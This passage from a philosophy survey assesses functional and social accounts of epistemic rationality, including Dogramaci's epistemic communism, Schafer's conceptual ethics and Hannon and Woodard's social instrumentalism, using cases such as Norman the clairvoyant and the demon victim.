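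Dogramaci accepts much of this. He claims only that the whole practice of evaluating beliefs serves our interest in truth. He adds that calculating when criticism would have little effect, and withholding it then, might take people too much effort. So he has to show that a practice that excuses Joe works better than one that doesn't. Daniel Greco suggested a reason to doubt this, though he didn't endorse it. A woman called Sneaky might also believe in coffee out of wishful thinking, but remember this and pretend to have forgotten. Criticising her is useful, and since people can rarely tell her from Joe, it might be best to criticise both, much as strict liability laws hold people responsible for harms they could not have foreseen.

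Dogramaci replies that people can do better by following two rules. They should criticise both Joe and Sneaky when they can't tell the two apart, and only Sneaky when they can. We have been told which is which, so we should not criticise Joe.

If this reply works, it seems to cover Norman the clairvoyant too. We could criticise people who use strange methods until we learn that the methods are reliable, and then stop. We have been told that Norman is reliable, yet Dogramaci thinks we are right to call him irrational. Dogramaci could say that criticising Norman still has a point, because Norman can learn to treat his visions as evidence, whereas Joe has nothing to change. But simply telling Norman that his visions are reliable would have the same effect, and that was Dogramaci's reason for saying that we need not criticise Joe once we have told him about his past.

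Severe delusions raise a different problem. Suppose a man believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. His belief seems clearly irrational, yet calling him irrational won't change his mind, and hardly anyone else needs to be discouraged from thinking like him. A defender can answer that he is ignoring his evidence, and that it is useful to criticise people who do that. This is plausible, but it relies on criticism being useful for a kind of belief, and we can sort beliefs into kinds in more than one way. Criticising Joe's belief is pointless if we class it with others whose grounds people have forgotten, but well worth doing if we class it with others that began in wishful thinking.

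*Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* argues against theories that take epistemic goals as fundamental. It says that, like ethical theories that put the good before the right, they often permit implausible trade-offs, such as believing one falsehood in order to gain many truths. Dogramaci replies that he is not offering a theory of this kind. He thinks that a belief is rational if and only if it comes from a rule that it is good for us to praise, but he denies that this explains why the belief is rational. His view may still permit such trade-offs, however. If praising some absurd rule happened to promote true belief, his principle would seem to imply that beliefs produced by that rule were rational. He could answer that the principle holds only in the actual world, where no absurd rule is worth praising.

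### Rival concepts and hidden properties

Sometimes several concepts would serve the same purpose, so the purpose doesn't determine which one we have. The need to avoid collisions explains why a country has a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but not why it chose the left. Dogramaci himself thinks that many sets of rules for forming beliefs would have served us equally well. He can say that our habits of praise and criticism show which set we have. But they can show this only if we have clear habits in the cases where the sets differ, and internalists and externalists differ most over cases that nobody encounters.

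A community might use either of two concepts of rational belief. The first requires only that the believer followed the community's rules, while the second also requires that those rules be reliable in her surroundings. If the rules were reliable wherever members of the community went, people would apply both concepts to the same beliefs, and both would keep their testimony equally safe. The purpose alone would therefore not settle what they should say about the demon victim. A defender could again appeal to simplicity and prefer the concept with fewer conditions, but that preference would have nothing to do with purpose. Functional arguments work better for cases that have everyday counterparts, such as a driver who trusts a faulty speedometer.

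Some words also seem to refer to a real property regardless of what people use them for. When people tell one another where to find water, they mostly want something to drink or wash with. Yet seawater is water, and a thirst-quenching liquid with a different chemistry would not be. Kornblith thinks knowledge is a natural kind, like gold. If rationality is one too, we should examine what rational beliefs have in common, and it hardly matters what people use the word for.

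One reply is that people use words like "gold" partly to talk about a kind of stuff whose nature they don't yet fully understand. For that purpose, the word should apply to whatever shares that nature, so its purpose still helps determine what it applies to. "Weed" is different because it means a plant growing where people don't want it, so a botanist couldn't discover that the weeds in a garden had never been weeds.

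It is hard to prove which sort of word "rational" is, but suppose psychologists found that a single brain process produces nearly all the beliefs we call rational, and that it also produces Norman's visions. Probably few people would conclude that Norman had been rational all along, the way they might conclude that an odd-looking metal had been gold. They would still want to know whether he had any reason to trust his visions. This suggests that "rational" is more like "weed" than "gold". A reliabilist can object that the property to look for is reliability, not a brain process. But people already know that Norman is reliable, and many still criticise him.

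### Describing a concept and recommending one

In appealing to simplicity, Dogramaci assumes that our concept still fits its purpose. Schafer takes seriously the possibility that it doesn't. If we treat indistinguishable situations alike only because our concept has drifted, then doing so is one of the "purely contingent, and perhaps unhappy" additions that he wants to separate from the essential parts of our practice. He calls this work "conceptual ethics", the study of which concepts people ought to use.

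The two methods can give different answers about the same case. Suppose that calling the demon victim rational does not serve the concept's purpose. If the concept fits its purpose, as Dogramaci assumes, then the victim is not rational. But if the concept no longer fits its purpose, people may be right to call him rational in the word's current sense, even though they might do better to use the word in a different sense.

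People may also disapprove of a concept's purpose. Dogramaci says that some slurs probably exist because they serve tribal interests, which many people reject on reflection. He thinks "irrational" is safe from this worry because everyone would endorse the goal of having true beliefs. But suppose he has the purpose wrong, and people call beliefs irrational mainly to show which group they themselves belong to. If a concept's purpose settles what it applies to, outsiders' beliefs would then be irrational whenever calling them irrational strengthens the group. Almost everyone would say instead that people had been misusing the word. So the assumption that purpose settles application is plausible only for purposes that the concept's users could openly accept.

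Someone who recommends a concept does not have to assume that its purpose settles what it applies to, because they are making no claim about what our present word applies to. The ameliorative approach that Srinivasan discusses recommends concepts in this way. Schafer can do the same, since he claims only that people need a form of evaluation that treats indistinguishable situations alike, whatever they call it. This makes his argument safer, but it also changes the subject a little, because BonJour and Cohen were making claims about the justification that people already attribute to one another. An externalist could agree that Schafer's concept is well worth having and deny that it is the one they were arguing about.

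### Whether the purpose already contains the answer

An internalist might say that we judge beliefs rational in order to guide people by what they can tell from their own point of view, while an externalist might say that we do so to keep track of reliable sources. Each description of the purpose leads almost immediately to one theory, so it gives people who reject that theory no reason to change their minds. A functional argument avoids this circularity if its opponents could accept its description of the purpose without already accepting its conclusion.

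Schafer's starting point passes this test, because a reliabilist can agree that we evaluate beliefs largely in order to regulate them. The choice that favours internalism comes later, when Schafer looks for kinds of planning that might be "congenial" to internalist intuitions and settles on first-person plans for what to believe in different situations. This is fair if he only wants to show that some important kind of evaluation is internalist, but it would be circular if he wanted to show that this is the main kind, because an externalist could in the same way select the task of deciding whom to trust.

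Dogramaci describes the purpose in terms an externalist would like, as protection from unreliable testimony, but still reaches internalist verdicts about Norman and the demon victim. His argument makes the suspicious assumption that "irrational" must serve a purpose that "unreliable" cannot. A simple reliabilist might say that the two words apply to the same beliefs, which would make one of them look redundant, so the assumption seems to exclude simple reliabilism from the start.

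However, the reliabilist can say that the words differ in force but not in extension. Calling a dog a cur instead of a mongrel adds contempt without changing which dogs we are talking about. Similarly, calling a belief "irrational" might add criticism to the information that it is unreliable. The assumption doesn't rule this out by itself. Dogramaci also has to show that criticism and information are useful in different cases, as his argument about Joe tries to do.

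Epistemic communism faces a further difficulty. Part of the case for it is that it explains people's verdicts on Norman and the demon victim, so an internalist who used it to show that these verdicts are correct would be relying on them twice. Her argument need not be circular in form, because it would start from the fact that people give the verdicts and conclude that the verdicts are true. But anyone who doubts the verdicts can reasonably ask for other evidence about the purpose. The weaker purpose in the argument about Joe is better supported, because the case for it relies on examples such as the gambler's fallacy, which both sides regard as irrational.

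### How to find out what a practice is for

Dogramaci says that a practice has a function if it exists because it efficiently promotes interests that people plausibly try to promote. A benefit therefore shows that a practice has a function only if the benefit helps explain why people engage in the practice.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, questions another proposal, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that human reasoning evolved partly to help people communicate. On their view, listeners are wary of false testimony, so speakers produce reasons to win them over. Their main evidence is people's strong tendency to find reasons for what they already believe, which would make sense if reasons are for persuading others. Dogramaci asks how this tendency benefits the speaker. A speaker would certainly gain if she could make people believe whatever suited her, but the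 tendency only helps her spread the beliefs she happens to have. If she convinces a neighbour of her views about how to find food, he may help to provide more for everyone, or he may leave less for her. We need some reason to expect that she will usually gain.

The same standard applies to Dogramaci's account of criticism. Dogramaci relies mostly on everyday experience to support his claim that criticism changes how people form beliefs. He grants that criticism often fails, and that it can backfire when it comes from an outsider, but suggests that people may overestimate how often this happens because they remember the frustrating occasions best. Everyday experience makes it plausible that criticism can make testimony safer, but it doesn't show that people criticise one another for that reason. Researchers could test whether people criticise bad reasoning more when they will later have to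 rely on the reasoner's word. If people mostly criticise political opponents whom they neither trust nor expect to influence, loyalty to their own group would be a better explanation.

Asking people why they criticise would not settle the question. Hannon and Woodard adopt Bernard Williams's idea that a community shares information better if its members value truthfulness for its own sake. Someone might therefore sincerely say she condemns wishful thinking because it is wrong, even if the practice of condemning it survives because it is useful.

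### Whether a useful standard gives anyone a reason

Even if a community benefits from having a standard, one of its members may not benefit from complying with it. This problem is clear from Thomas Kelly's 2003 critique of instrumentalism, the view that people ought to follow epistemic norms because doing so helps them achieve their goals. Hannon and Woodard explain the critique with the case of Max, who has missed the last episode of his favourite television series and badly wants not to know what happens. A colleague then tells him that his favourite character dies. Max now has excellent reason to believe this, although believing it frustrates his goal. Kelly concludes that what people have reason to believe does not depend on their goals in the way instrumentalism implies.

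Dogramaci agrees with Kelly that serving the believer's goals doesn't make a belief rational. He claims instead that having a practice of evaluating beliefs serves our interests, so Kelly's critique doesn't refute functional arguments. But it raises the question of why Max should care about a standard that exists largely for other people's benefit.

Kornblith argues that people get whatever they want more effectively if their beliefs are true. Hannon and Woodard object that someone might decide, for no reason at all, that there are 1,765,920 blades of grass in Central Park. He has violated an epistemic norm, but it is hard to think of any goal of his that will suffer. Even if following the evidence is a good general policy, that gives him no reason to follow it here, just as a map that is usually accurate gives you no reason to follow it where you reasonably believe it will lead you astray.

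Hannon and Woodard appeal instead to the goals of the community. People need to rely on one another's testimony, so they hold each other to shared norms whether or not a particular person gains by complying. As Hannon and Woodard put it, "epistemic norms are in force because they are enforced". They call a norm inescapable if it applies to everyone, whatever their goals, so that others can appropriately hold them to account. They call it strongly categorical if it also gives everyone a reason to comply. They think epistemic norms are inescapable but not strongly categorical, so someone could be open to criticism for violating a norm without having any reason to comply with it. They expect such people to be extremely rare, because most of us want others to trust and respect us.

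Michelle Dyke's earlier social theory held that a group's aims give its members reasons, and critics asked why those aims should do so. Hannon and Woodard avoid that question, but they have to defend blaming people who had no reason to do otherwise. Derek Parfit thought we cannot blame such people, and Dyke (2024) argues in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame* that warranted blame is a challenge for most forms of instrumentalism. Hannon and Woodard reply with Williams's example of a man who is nasty to his wife and has no motive to change. They say we can criticise him without showing that he has a reason to be nicer. This is convincing if criticising him only means saying what is wrong with him, but it is harder to accept if it means blaming him, because it seems unfair to blame someone while granting that he had no reason to do otherwise.

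*Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?* (2023) argues that instrumentalists were wrong to appeal to communities at all. It distinguishes the problem of people who are indifferent to a truth from that of people who, like Max, want to avoid it, and argues that instrumentalism about individuals can deal with both problems better than social instrumentalism can. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) examines whether serving collective goals could explain why epistemic norms have unconditional authority over people.

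In *Epistemic Practices*, Fleisher defends another social account, which treats epistemic norms as the internal norms of social practices that aim to promote epistemic values and do so reliably enough. This would help explain why the norms apply to people who don't care about epistemic goals, just as a chess player who doesn't care about winning still breaks the rules if she moves her rook diagonally. The reliability requirement would also exclude a cult whose members all follow the same disastrous rules. But it makes the account partly externalist, because people may be unable to tell whether their own practice is reliable enough.

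Internalists such as Pollock should be wary of social accounts for a related reason. They want norms that can guide the person they apply to, but a community can enforce a norm on someone who sees no reason to follow it. Norman's neighbours might have good reason, as a community, to hold him to their usual rules even if he would gain nothing by changing how he forms beliefs. If that is why he is irrational, internalists are right about the verdict, but the verdict does not depend on how things are from Norman's own point of view.
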